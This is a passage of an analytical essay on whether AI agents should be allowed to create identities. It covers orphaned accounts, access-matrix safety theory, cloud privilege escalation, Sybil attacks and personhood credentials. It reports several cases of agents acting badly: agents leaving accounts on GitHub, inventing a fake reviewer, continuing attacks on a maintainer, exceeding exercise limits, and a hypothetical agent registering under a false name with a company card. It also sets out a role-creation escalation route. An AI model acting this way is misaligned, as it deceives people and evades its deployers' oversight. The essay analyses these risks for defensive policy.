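4. An identity that an agent creates alone therefore has no accountable owner, and it may go on working after the agent has shut down.

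The demand for traceability is easier to defend if it is limited to actions that change records, spend money, reach private data or affect other people. Most accounts worth creating allow at least one of these. Demanding traceability for every action is too strong. NIST recognises guest and anonymous accounts, although it suggests that organisations may wish to prohibit them, and it allows some actions without identification, such as visiting a public website.

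An organisation can name a sponsor after an account is created, and has to do so whenever the person in charge of a service account changes jobs. But it is easier to require a sponsor at creation, because the system can block the account until somebody accepts responsibility. Once created, the account works with or without an owner. If it has none, someone has to notice, find out what the account is for, and persuade a colleague to take it on.

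Answering for an account means explaining what it did, correcting mistakes and bearing the consequences. An agent can do some of the first two while it is running, although its explanations may be poor. Mythos 5, for example, gave poor reasons for treating a real maintainer as simulated. An agent cannot pay a fine or lose its job, and there may be nothing left to question after the run ends. The Five Eyes agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability and "risk ownership" for agents in their policies, which assumes that a person or organisation will hold both.

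The argument that an account has "no accountable owner" shows only that nobody has the job of looking after it, not that nobody is liable for it. An account is orphaned if it still works but nobody has that job. An agent's account can be orphaned as soon as it is created, whereas an employee's usually becomes orphaned when the employee leaves.

Such accounts can indeed outlive the agent, as the ones left on GitHub in the AISI incident did.

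### Deployers, logs and human carelessness

The deployer, the organisation that runs the agent, is often liable for the accounts the agent creates, which is a good reason not to let it blame its software. But a company can be fully liable for an account that none of its staff knows about, so liability does little to help an administrator who finds a strange account and has to decide whether to delete it. The administrator still needs to know whom to ask, whether a payroll process depends on the account, and when it should have expired.

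A better reply is that logs can record which agent created the account. AC-2 has an optional addition that requires the system to log every account creation automatically, and Microsoft's directory already does this for agent identities. If the parent agent is recorded in the log and has a sponsor, the organisation could make that sponsor responsible for everything the agent creates. The new identity would then have an owner from the start, and the accountability argument would no longer justify a complete ban.

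This works only if the log reliably identifies the right person, which it can't do when an agent uses an employee's login. Fisher and Galluzzo raise the same problem with agents that run under local user accounts. The Five Eyes agencies warn that systems with many agents can produce fragmented logs and chains of decisions that are difficult to reconstruct. When an agent creates an account at an outside service, the creation log belongs to that service.

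Knowing who made an account also doesn't ensure that anyone decides whether to keep it. A sponsor who inherits 40 accounts without being told about them is their owner in name only. The inheritance rule has little effect unless the sponsor receives notice of each new identity and can shut it down. A company can also hold a manager responsible afterwards for whatever an agent creates without ever having authorised the agent to create it.

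People leave orphaned accounts too, which is why NIST has a control for disabling accounts that no longer have a user. The evidence does not show that agents orphan a larger share of the accounts they create. An organisation that tolerates hundreds of forgotten service accounts has little basis for treating an agent's single trial account as an emergency.

An agent's unrequested account is still a risk, even though people leave orphaned accounts too. An employee's account normally had an approver and a known user, so there is a former manager to ask and a resignation date to work from. An agent's unrequested account may have neither an approver nor a known user. Agents can also create accounts much faster than people can, so an ordinary rate of neglect would leave more orphaned accounts. Existing orphaned accounts also become more dangerous as agents spread. NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo warn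 that an agent trying to finish its task may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access, even if its own permissions are narrow. People's record of leaving orphaned accounts is therefore a reason to clean up old accounts before deploying agents, and it does not justify letting agents add new ones.

### A trial account, one year later

Suppose a company asks an agent to compare three invoicing products. Two have public documentation, but the third requires a trial account, so the agent registers under the invented name "Alex Morgan", with a new mailbox at a free email provider. It uploads 300 real customer invoices to test the software, writes its comparison and stops. The form required a card and the agent had access to a company one, so the trial turns into a paid subscription. A year later, someone in finance notices the monthly charge.

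Nobody at the company can close the account immediately. The password was in the agent's working files, which the company deleted long ago, and the reset link goes to a mailbox that nobody can open. The company has to convince the vendor that it owns an account registered under an invented name. The card statement helps, but a careful vendor will hesitate, because an impostor might tell a similar story. If the agent had used an address on the company's domain, an administrator could have opened the mailbox and reset the password in a few minutes.

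The company can stop further charges today by blocking the card, but it may still owe for the past year, since the vendor provided the service and had no reason to think the sign-up was unauthorised. The company could argue that nobody had agreed to the contract, but the outcome would depend on the vendor's terms and local law. If the monthly fee is small, the company will probably pay. It would still have to decide whose budget the money comes from, since neither the manager who asked for the comparison nor the team that set up the agent agreed to a subscription.

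The serious problem is the invoices, which the vendor has held for a year. Its staff may be able to read them, and anyone with the password can. The company's own copy of the password is gone, but other copies may exist. Fisher and Galluzzo note that keys and tokens often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs, and a password can end up in the same places. If a customer had asked the company during that year to delete their data, the company would have missed the vendor's copy of the invoices and told the customer, in good faith, that everything was gone.

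Few of the controls in this section would have found the account. The company's AC-2 review covers only accounts on its own systems, and its registry of agents has no entry for Alex Morgan. Blocking unregistered keys protects the company's servers, which this account never accessed. Monitoring outgoing traffic might have caught the upload if someone had been watching for it.

An employee could have caused much of the same trouble by signing up for the trial and then resigning. But the employee would probably have used a work address, and a former colleague could have called them. If the agent had stopped at the registration form and asked, the manager might have told it to use made-up invoices and a company mailbox, or to skip the third product. At a minimum, the company would have had a name and an end date on file, and somebody could have cancelled the trial before the first payment.

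## Why new identities make permissions hard to predict

A sponsor who approves a new identity needs some idea of what it could lead to, but the permissions on the request form show only what it can do on its first day. Other people and programs may give it more permissions later, and it may use the ones it has to change permissions elsewhere. If it can also create identities, the sponsor has to consider identities that don't exist yet.

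Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s, and their results support a second argument against letting agents create identities. An organisation should be able to work out in advance what an agent could ever gain access to. No method can do this in every case if agents can create new identities, so the organisation should not let agents create them. The claim that no method works in every case rests on a theorem, but the conclusion needs more qualification than people who cite the theorem tend to give it.

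### The access matrix and the safety question

An access matrix is a table of who may do what. Each row stands for a subject, meaning anything that can act, such as a person, a program or an AI agent. Each column stands for an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. Subjects have columns too, because one subject can have rights over another.

The matrix changes as people work. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes every change as a command. A command checks that certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of steps. There are only six kinds of step: adding or removing a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. They argue that almost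 every protection scheme proposed by 1976 could be written this way.

The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, however long, could put a particular right in a cell that doesn't contain it now. An administrator would usually ask it about one case, such as whether a particular agent could ever read a particular file. The answer is trivially yes if the file's owner is free to give access away, so Harrison and colleagues advise removing the owner and other trusted subjects from the matrix before asking.

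### Three subjects and a salary file

Suppose a company has an onboarding service, an AI agent and a salary file. The onboarding service has a "share" right on the file, which it uses to give new members of the payroll team access. The agent has no rights to the file, and an administrator has decided that it should never read it. The system has three commands:

- *Create.* Any subject may create another. The creator gets "control" over the new subject, and the new subject gets a "new" mark in its own cell.
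- *Welcome.* If one subject has "share" on a file and another has the "new" mark, the second gets "read" on the file.
- *Act through.* If one subject controls another that can read a file, the first gets "read" on the file as well.

The agent creates a third subject, Helper. The onboarding service welcomes Helper as it would any newcomer, and the agent then reads the file through Helper. The matrix now looks like this:

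| | Onboarding | Agent | Helper | Salary file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onboarding | – | – | – | share |
| Agent | – | – | control | read |
| Helper | – | – | new | read |

Each command is reasonable on its own. New staff need their team's files, and whoever sets up a program has to be able to run it. Without *Create*, no subject would have had the "new" mark or controlled another, so the other two commands would never have applied and the agent could never have read the file.

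The administrator's decision covered only the agent's own row. Any access list that blocks identities by name has this weakness, because a new identity's name isn't on the list.

The example also shows a difficulty with removing trusted subjects. An auditor would probably trust the onboarding service, which never gives the agent anything, and would delete its row before running the test. *Welcome* could then never apply, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the agent could not get access to the file. Course slides from Purdue University list the removal of trusted subjects among the problems with the definition of safety.

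### Why no general method exists

When there are only three commands, anyone can find the route by reading them. But Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it for every system.

The proof builds an access matrix that behaves like a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in that cell, and each subject "owns" the next one, which keeps the cells in order. Another right marks the machine's current position and state. Each of the machine's instructions becomes a command that checks and changes these rights. When the machine moves past the last cell it has used, a command creates a new subject for the next cell.

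One particular right enters the matrix exactly when the machine reaches its final state. A method that could always determine whether this right will ever appear could therefore also determine whether any given program will ever finish. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no method can do this for every program. The proof for permissions depends on being able to create subjects, because otherwise the tape would have a fixed length.

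Some systems do not even have a method that works for them alone. Harrison and colleagues describe a system with a fixed set of commands for which no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting matrix.

If no command can create anything, the number of possible matrices is finite, and a computer could in principle check them all. The problem is still PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. All known methods for such problems can take exponentially long in the worst case. Ten subjects, ten files and two kinds of right allow 2<sup>400</sup> different matrices, a number with 121 digits, although a good program would not need to check most of them. A quota on new identities, like Microsoft's limit of 250 for each blueprint, therefore makes the question answerable in principle, but answering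 it can still be hard.

About three decades later, Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, reported two errors in the 1976 paper. One was in a proof about systems in which each command has a single step. The proof left out commands that delete rights, but under the paper's own definition, regaining a lost right counts as a leak. They repaired the proof, and its result still holds.

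The other error was in a method for turning a question about one particular object into the general question. Tripunitara and Li found five flaws in it and noted that even a working version would not have shown whether the narrower question was decidable. They instead reduced the general question to the narrower one, which shows that the narrower one is undecidable too. They also proved that the question administrators most often ask, whether a given subject can ever get a given right to a given object, is undecidable. Later papers had asserted this result, but Tripunitara and Li knew of no earlier proof. The main theorem needed only a minor correction.

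### Limits on creation that restore an answer

Lipton and Snyder showed in the 1970s that the safety question is decidable if the number of subjects is fixed, even if those subjects can keep creating files. An agent can therefore make the question undecidable by continually adding new subjects, but not by writing new documents.

Allowing only one step in each command also works, but it is very restrictive. *The Typed Access Matrix Model* (Sandhu, 1992) points out that a one-step command can create a subject but cannot also record who created it, so the new subject starts with an empty row in the access matrix. An organisation that wants to trace identities to a sponsor could hardly use such a system.

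Forbidding the removal of rights does not help much. Sandhu reports that safety is still undecidable in such systems if commands can check two cells of the matrix before acting. *Welcome* and *Act through* both do this, so ordinary rules fall within the undecidable class.

A more useful approach limits who may create what. Sandhu's 1988 paper *The Schematic Protection Model* describes a model in which every subject receives a permanent type at creation. The administrator lists which types may create which others. If you draw each type as a point, with an arrow to every type it may create, the pattern of arrows largely determines whether the safety question has a computable answer.

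A company might have three types of agent. Orchestrators may create workers and tool-runners, workers may create tool-runners, and tool-runners may not create any agents. No agent can create another of its own type, directly or through the agents it creates. Sandhu proved that safety is decidable for systems like this, so the administrator can work out before deployment every permission these agents could ever gain, even without knowing how many workers the orchestrators will create.

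UC Davis' *Lecture 3, April 3* (2026), from a course on information security, describes the method. Each subject first creates one child of every type it is allowed to create, and the children do the same. This must end, because each generation has fewer types left to create. One child can stand for all its siblings of the same type, since the rules treat them alike. The analyst then applies all the other rules until nothing changes, and the result shows every right that the original subjects could ever obtain. In the example, four subjects (the orchestrator, a worker, and one tool-runner for each) are enough to represent the orchestrator and everything it might start.

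The number of subjects grows quickly with the number of agent types. If a company has 20 types and each may create all the types below it, a single subject at the top expands to 524,288 subjects. A company that uses this method should therefore keep its list of types short.

An agent that starts copies of itself creates subjects of its own type, which appears in the drawing as an arrow from a type to itself. Safety is still decidable if creation is attenuating, which roughly means that the child is no more powerful than its parent. Sandhu requires that the parent also receive every right that the child receives at creation, and that if the parent receives a right over the child, it also receive that right over itself.

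The second condition exists because a child that starts with no more access than its parent can still be more powerful if it can receive things that the parent cannot. In the salary example, Helper's "new" mark let the onboarding service give it the file. Sandhu also offers a stricter version of attenuation, in which the parent can pass on only the rights it already has over itself. If the agent and Helper were of the same type, this version would have denied Helper the "new" mark, and the agent could not have used Helper to reach the file.

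Safety is undecidable in general when a cycle of creation includes more than one type, for example when workers may create orchestrators and orchestrators may create workers. Attenuation doesn't solve the problem, because Sandhu's conditions apply only when a type creates its own type. Some particular systems with such cycles may still be easy to analyse, but the administrator cannot assume that theirs will be.

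By 1988 Sandhu had not found a realistic policy that needed a creation cycle longer than one, and he argued that organisations are naturally hierarchical. Teams of AI agents may be less hierarchical. If a coding agent can start a testing agent and a testing agent can start a coding agent, the two types form a cycle of length two. The designer can usually remove the cycle, either by ranking the types and letting each create only lower-ranked types, or by merging the two types and requiring attenuation.

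A decidable system can still be unsafe. When there are no cycles, the model still allows a weak type to create a stronger one. Sandhu describes an ordinary user who creates a powerful "system manager" to experiment with in isolation. The analysis can show whether the isolation would hold, but the administrator still has to act on the result.

The answer may also take too long to compute. Sandhu shows that in the typed version of the access matrix, deciding safety without cycles is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. If commands only add rights, limiting each one to three parameters makes the analysis polynomial, and so usually manageable. All three commands in the salary example would qualify.

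### A recent result for a modern standard

Newer access-control systems have similar difficulties. In *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) studied Next Generation Access Control, an American national standard that grew out of work at NIST. It represents permissions as a network of users, resources and their attributes, such as "teacher" or "confidential". A user can reach a resource if a suitable path connects them, and the system is safe if no sequence of commands can open a new path.

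Tan and colleagues show that deciding safety in this model is coNP-complete. If a system is unsafe, listing the commands that open the new path proves it, and a computer can check that list quickly. No known method can quickly confirm in every case that a safe system is safe.

Even this result depends on each command performing only one operation, and on new users and resources coming from a finite set that the analyst knows in advance. An organisation that lets agents create identities would therefore have to cap the number of identities for the result to apply.

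Tan and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that is much faster than trying every combination. But it performs nearly at its worst when users have to choose between attributes that exclude each other, such as "teacher", "student" and "staff". Each user with a three-way choice triples the number of combinations the algorithm has to examine, so 40 such users produce about 12 quintillion. Rules on separation of duties often take this form, and these sensible security measures can therefore make the system harder to analyse. The researchers have not yet tested the algorithm on realistic data, so it may do better in practice.

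### Creating a role in the cloud

In a cloud system, an agent that can create identities can sometimes gain more access in only a few steps. On AWS, one policy lists who may assume a role and use its permissions, and other policies define those permissions. Suppose an agent may create roles and attach any policy to them, but has no access to the company's databases. It creates a role that it is allowed to assume, attaches the ready-made policy that gives full administrator access, and assumes the role. The agent can now read or delete the databases.

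Anyone allowed to create a role and attach any policy to it therefore has every permission in practice, whatever permissions they were given. The exceptions are limits set from above by someone else, such as an explicit denial across the whole account or a permission ceiling, which caps what a new identity can ever do. Security teams call gaining permissions this way privilege escalation, and the agent in Dern's hypothetical cloud-cost example used a version of it.

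An agent's ability to gain permissions depends mostly on whether it can attach policies. An agent that can attach any policy to its own identity doesn't need a new role to gain access. If it can create roles but not attach policies, the new role has no permissions and is harmless until some other rule gives it access, as the onboarding service did for Helper.

A new role makes the escalation harder to notice. A reviewer who looks up the agent's own permissions will not see the database permission, because it belongs to the role. To see what the agent can do, the reviewer has to check every role the agent may assume, and then every role that those roles may assume.

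A company that would never knowingly give an agent full administrator access might well give it these two permissions. Software that sets up new services often needs to create roles for them, and an agent that takes over the job may inherit the same permissions. An administrator can find out who has both with a fairly simple search, and should do so before considering the theoretical problems involving Turing machines.

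### What the argument supports

The theorem concerns the general case, and a particular company's system may be easy to analyse, as Harrison and colleagues acknowledge. They compare the safety question with a problem in programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, meaning that it allows two readings of the same line, so language designers use a restricted class of grammars for which a reliable test exists. In 1976 it seemed very difficult to find an equally useful class of access-control systems, but Sandhu's 1988 limits on creation are a good candidate. The theorem is therefore a reason to restrict which agents can create which identities, but only a weak reason to forbid creation altogether.

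Permissions can remain predictable even when a system allows unlimited creation. Lipton and Snyder's take-grant model lets subjects create others freely, but Sandhu notes that a computer can settle its safety question in linear time. This is possible because the model's rules for passing on rights are very simple, though they are too simple for many real policies. In *Safety Decidability for Pre-Authorization Usage Control with Finite Attribute Domains*, Rajkumar and Sandhu prove that safety is decidable in a more modern model with unlimited creation of objects, as long as each attribute can take only finitely many values.

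A ban would also achieve less than the argument suggests. It would make the safety question solvable in general, but the question would still be PSPACE-complete, so answering it could take too long. The company's permissions would still change as staff joined and administrators set up new services.

Administrators are the most obvious objection to the argument. They create accounts every day and can usually give them any permission, so the worst case for almost any company is that an administrator gives away every permission. Sandhu makes the same point about the superuser, the all-powerful account on Unix systems. An analysis is only interesting if we assume that superusers won't use their powers arbitrarily. Companies have some reason to assume this about human administrators, because there are few of them, their colleagues know them, and they can lose their jobs.

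The same assumption is harder to make about an agent. Sandhu recommends assuming the worst about how rights spread, because a Trojan horse, a program with hidden code, can change permissions without its user's instruction. An agent can do this without hidden code, simply because the change would help it finish its task. AISI's agents went outside the limits of their exercise for much the same reason.

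An employee who cannot open the salary file will normally ask for access or give up. The employee could in theory find the route through the onboarding service, but few people would look for it, and hardly anyone would work through a route with ten steps across five systems. Companies get a good deal of protection from how tedious such routes are to find. The safety question counts every route that exists, however obscure, so it greatly overstates the danger from a company's staff. It overstates the danger from a searching agent less, because the agent can list its permissions, read the documentation and try combinations for hours at little cost, and will therefore find more of the routes.

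The evidence for this is indirect, because AISI's agents had instructions to break in and were not looking for gaps in an employer's directory. Capable agents will probably find some of these routes, but this incident is not enough to estimate how often.

Defenders could also have an agent search for escalation routes in a copy of the company's directory before deploying any other agents. If it finds a route, the list of commands proves that the system is unsafe, but a failed search is much weaker evidence of safety because a better search might succeed. Limits on creating identities are more dependable because they let the company rule out whole classes of routes without finding each one.

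Some new identities also make a system safer. Sandhu describes a way to let a colleague read a confidential document but not copy it. The system creates a separate subject that can read the document but cannot write to anything or create further subjects. A company could confine a sub-agent that handles sensitive files in the same way, although the sub-agent would need a narrow channel to report its results. A ban on all new identities would also prevent these protections.

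The argument applies mainly to an organisation's own directory and cloud, and to sub-agents that work inside them. An account at an outside service is a row in that service's access matrix, which the organisation cannot see or analyse. The account normally starts with no rights to the organisation's files and can reach only what the agent uploads or shares with it. The trial account in the name of Alex Morgan had no owner, which was a much bigger problem than any permission it might later have gained.

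## One agent passing for many people

An account at an outside service may be harmful even with almost no permissions, because it can make one actor look like two. Many safeguards rely on counting identities. A company requires two people to approve a payment, a website allows each account a certain number of requests an hour, and a buyer trusts a seller who has 40 good reviews. These safeguards all assume that different identities belong to different actors. An agent that creates identities for itself can make that assumption false without breaking into anything.

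In what security researchers call a Sybil attack, one actor uses many identities to pass for many independent actors. The third main argument against letting agents create identities is that they could use them for such attacks. Unlike the arguments about accountability and permissions, this one mostly concerns harm to strangers, such as the other users of a website.

### What extra accounts buy

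If a service allows each account 100 requests an hour, an agent with ten accounts can make 1,000. A limit meant to make copying the whole database take a week would let this agent do it in less than a day.

An agent that votes through several accounts changes the result only if it has enough of them to swing the majority. If nine honest people vote against a proposal, an agent voting for it loses with eight accounts but wins with ten. Real cases can involve far more fake participants. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) cites nearly 18 million comments that bots generated for a US consultation on internet regulation in 2017.

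An agent needs the fewest accounts when it is trying to get around an approval rule. If two accounts other than the author's must approve a software change, the agent needs three accounts, one to write the change and two to approve it. The agent that invented a reviewer on GitHub needed only two accounts because it just had to persuade a maintainer.

Reputations are also counts, usually of past dealings. *Internet 3.0* (2025) simulated a ranking of AI agents in which five to ten colluding agents mostly called one another. Of the four ranking methods tested, the one that measured only usage gave the colluders the most weight. A method that also considered how well agents performed gave them much less, but the simulation made the colluders slightly slower and riskier than average, and colluders that performed well would be harder to demote.

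### Douceur's result

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked when a computer can tell that two strangers on a network are separate actors. It can learn about them from a trusted agency, from its own tests or from other strangers. Without the agency, the computer can test them directly only by demanding something that one actor could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one puzzle normally takes.

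Such tests fail because a puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, perhaps someone with an old laptop. An actor with 500 times the laptop's computing power can then solve 500 puzzles at once and pass for 500 participants. The tests must also happen simultaneously. Otherwise the actor can solve puzzles under one name after another and collect as many names as it likes.

Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't help much. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, an actor that gets five false names accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an actor with no more computing power than the old laptop can exploit members who test newcomers at different times. If there are 100 honest members, it can show a different name to each group of five and get 20 names accepted.

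Douceur concludes that without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. All participants would need nearly equal resources, everybody would have to test all identities at the same time, and each identity would need more participants to vouch for it than there are dishonest or faulty participants. Equal resources are even less plausible when one participant is a person with a phone and another is an agent with a cloud-computing budget. CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles on sign-up pages, were meant to avoid this problem by testing for human attention instead of computing power, but Adler and colleagues consider them inadequate against capable AI.

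The authority need not be formal. A website operator who asks for a phone number relies, perhaps unknowingly, on phone companies to keep numbers scarce. Douceur warns that an apparently unrelated change to such a mechanism can remove the protection, and virtual phone numbers have had roughly that effect.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from open environments with no central authority. Douceur's result mainly affects open environments. An organisation that governs every agent already has an authority in its own directory, where it can look up who runs each agent, provided the agents cannot add themselves.

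### Shedding a bad record

An agent can also benefit from using new identities one at a time. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied what happens when anyone can drop a name with a bad record and return under a new one.

In their model, people meet in random pairs and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheaters get nothing. Everybody can look up the history of every name. If names are permanent, people can punish anyone who misbehaved in the previous round, and almost everybody cooperates.

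If people can change names freely, a cheat can take the 2 points and come back as a newcomer. Nobody can distinguish the cheat from a real newcomer, so the others have to treat all newcomers badly enough to make starting again unattractive. In the model, established members sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it until they have a record of their own. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues" and prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better.

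The loss depends on turnover. If a share α of participants leaves each round and new people replace them, the fraction of the possible benefit lost is α/(2 − α). When a tenth leave each round, so that people stay for ten rounds on average, the loss is about 5%. When a fifth leave, it is 11%. The proof covers only turnover below 30%, so it doesn't apply directly to agents that get a new identity for every task. But the loss rises with turnover, which suggests that a marketplace full of such agents would have to be quite unfriendly to all of them.

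Newcomers do face dues in practice. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and among people who traded playing cards online, the newcomer had to send a card first. AISI's agent considered continuing under a new identity when someone challenged its code. If many agents switch identities like this, honest newcomers will be worse off.

### Testing the argument

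The argument for a ban can now be put in four steps:

1. Some safeguards work only if different identities belong to different, independent actors.
2. An agent that may create identities can have as many as it wants.
3. The identities it creates are not independent of one another.
4. An agent that may create identities can therefore defeat these safeguards, so nobody should let it create them.

The first premise is true, but a new account matters only where it counts automatically. If a company accepts approvals only from named employees, an agent's new accounts can't add approvals. Public votes, free trials and per-account limits are more exposed because they usually count anyone who signs up. Some decisions don't depend on how many accounts take a side, as when the student on GitHub settled the dispute by running the code.

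The number of identities an agent can get depends on the service. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in early 2026, had almost no barrier. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, an account of the site's flaws by the security company Wiz, anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program. Other services check phone numbers or payment cards, which makes accounts more expensive but does not stop people from buying them. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that illicit account registration was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022. That range is too wide to show much more than that a market exists, but an agent with money could buy accounts there too.

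The third premise is plainly true when a single agent runs ten accounts, but less obviously true when the accounts belong to separate agents.

### Copies of the same model

Suppose a company runs two review agents on the same model. An administrator authorized both, each has its own name and sponsor, and neither sees the other's review. When both approve something, the company counts two approvals. No one has deceived anybody, but the second approval may add very little because both agents run on the same model.

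If each reviewer misses one dangerous change in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss one in a hundred. If they always make the same mistakes, both will miss one in ten, and the second reviewer adds nothing. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 5.5 in a hundred. That is more than half the risk with one reviewer, and more than five times the risk the company would expect if it assumed the mistakes were independent.

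Copies of a model have the same training, so a code change written to mislead one will often mislead another. In the replay of the GitHub incident, for example, Mythos 5 kept attacking in every trial that included the full set of clarifications. Those trials all began from the same summary and involved no reviewing, so they don't show how often copies miss the same faults in code review. A company can measure that by giving both agents changes with known faults and counting how many both miss.

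Human reviewers are not fully independent either. They may have learned from the same textbook, and a junior employee may approve whatever a senior one has approved. But each can be blamed individually, and an attacker has to deceive or bribe each one. Until a company has measured how much its agents' errors overlap, it should count approvals from copies of one model as a single approval and require a second one from a person.

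*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists among its threats an adversary who runs many "distinct, individually-valid agent identities". Checking each identity separately would not reveal the attack, because each one is valid. Detecting it requires checking whether the same party controls many of them.

### What a label can fix

A service could require agents to label their accounts. This would address one kind of deception, since other users would know they were not talking to a person. If agents labeled their accounts honestly, the service could also exclude them from a vote, and readers could discount their reviews.

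A label does not fix the count. Ten accounts marked "AI agent" can still make 1,000 requests an hour. Moltbook presented all its members as agents, and had 1.5 million of them, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in its database, or 88 agents for each owner. A reader who saw hundreds of agents agree could not tell whether hundreds of people had set them up or only a handful. (The label itself was also unreliable, because people could post as agents and the site had no way to check.)

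Adler and colleagues describe a related deception in which an AI system admits to being an agent but claims to act for a user who doesn't exist. For example, a buyer on an auction site could send several agents to make low offers, so that the seller thinks the item is worth less than it is. Each agent is honestly labelled as an AI, but the seller also needs to know that they all work for the same buyer, though not necessarily who the buyer is.

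The argument therefore supports a narrower rule than the one it proposes. One extra identity that openly shares a sponsor with the agent that created it does not distort a count, because anyone counting can treat the two as one. The harm comes when the common control of several identities is hidden, or when a system ignores it. An organisation could forbid its agents to use more than one identity in the same vote or review, or to claim the same allowance, without banning the creation of identities altogether, although it would have to detect violations.

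### Fees, waiting periods and sponsors

The simplest remedy is to charge for each identity. Friedman and Resnick show why the right price is hard to set. In their example, losing a given sum hurts a rich participant only a hundredth as much as a poor one. Cheating once gains one extra point, so the fee must be at least 100 to deter a rich participant from cheating and then paying to return. A participant who stays for the average ten rounds can expect only about 10 points from cooperating. A fee of 100 would therefore keep out every poor participant, while a fee the poor could afford would not deter the rich from cheating.

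Agents with payment cards make this worse. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, the engineer argues that agents that can pay can monopolise scarce goods such as tickets. The World Foundation supports a competing remedy, but the same point also follows from Friedman and Resnick's model.

A service can instead give new accounts little influence until they have been useful for a while. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes this for a knowledge base that agents write and review together, and shows that each false identity then adds at most a small fixed amount of influence. It also concedes that creating agent identities costs almost nothing, so thousands of them could outweigh trusted members. If a new account's vote counts for a hundredth of a trusted member's, 1,000 new accounts outvote nine trusted members, so the service would also need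 to limit registrations.

Waiting periods also do little to stop an agent that can register 50 accounts today and leave them unused for six months with almost no effort. They mainly hurt people who join because they need help the same day.

Counting sponsors is more accurate than counting accounts. If ten accounts have one sponsor, they share 100 requests an hour, and the agent gains nothing by creating an eleventh. This takes little work inside an organisation whose registry already lists the sponsors. It can be unfair to large organisations, since 300 employees whose agents have the same sponsor would share one allowance, but an administrator can adjust for that.

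An outside service needs someone to verify that the sponsors are real and distinct. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying every agent identity to a person or company whose legal identity has been checked, so that each identity takes real-world resources to create. Counting sponsors would still not give an exact number of people, because one person can own several companies. Many services also have no good reason to demand a legal identity from everyone who wants to post a comment.

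### Proving that a person exists without naming them

A personhood credential is digital proof that a distinct person is behind an account, without revealing who that person is. Adler and colleagues require that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to trace its use from one service to another, even if the issuer and the services share their records.

Before issuing a credential, the issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before, perhaps using a tax number, a passport or a body scan. The credential stays on the person's device. When a website requests it, the device produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the holder has a valid credential and has not yet used it on that site, and reveals nothing else. The website can then allow one account per person, and anyone it bans cannot return with the same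 credential.

Friedman and Resnick had proposed something similar in 2001, using an analogy to explain how an issuer can certify a name without seeing it. You write your new pseudonym on a sheet of paper and seal it in an envelope with carbon paper. The issuer checks who you are, confirms that you have not asked before and signs the outside. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet, which you take out and use. The issuer could still guess your pseudonym if it appears just after the signing, so you wait a random time before using it. Ford and Strauss suggested enrolling people at parties because they thought online misbehaviour usually comes from disposable identities rather than anonymity.

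The 2024 proposal depends on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or to break strong cryptography. Issuers will have to keep checking the assumption about cryptography as AI gets better at mathematics.

The limit of one credential per person also applies separately to each issuer. Adler and colleagues prefer to have several issuers, to avoid giving one institution too much power. If a website accepts five issuers, a person could hold five accounts. That hardly matters for a free trial, but in a vote, two people with five credentials each would defeat nine people with one each.

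### Privacy and exclusion

People will speak freely with a credential only if they believe it is anonymous. Someone who criticises their government may not trust a cryptographic proof of anonymity, particularly if that government issued the credential. The credential also does not prevent ordinary tracking through browsers. A government might refuse credentials to dissidents, and once most users have credentials, readers may dismiss anyone without one as a bot.

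Many people would struggle to get a personhood credential. Adler and colleagues report that about 850 million people have no official identification, and that 3.3 billion lack an official digital identity for online transactions. Issuers that don't rely on government documents could help some of them, but systems that scan people's bodies raise other concerns. Governments restricted data collection by Worldcoin, the largest such system in 2024, though they later lifted some of the restrictions.

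People may also sell their credentials, or repeatedly verify accounts for bots to use. Regular renewal and limits on each credential make this less profitable, but renewal is a nuisance for everyone else. A person who loses their phone also needs a way to recover their credential without getting a second one.

These objections are much stronger when a service requires the credential for something people need, such as a government benefit, than when the credential gives access to an optional extra.

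### Credentials for agents in 2026

Companies have begun to use personhood checks to count the people behind agents. World, formerly Worldcoin, launched a toolkit called AgentKit on 17 March 2026, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. The toolkit lets a person whom World has verified link their proof of personhood to an AI agent. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded World, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. *Personhood credentials* had two people who worked at OpenAI among its lead authors, but it does not endorse any particular system.

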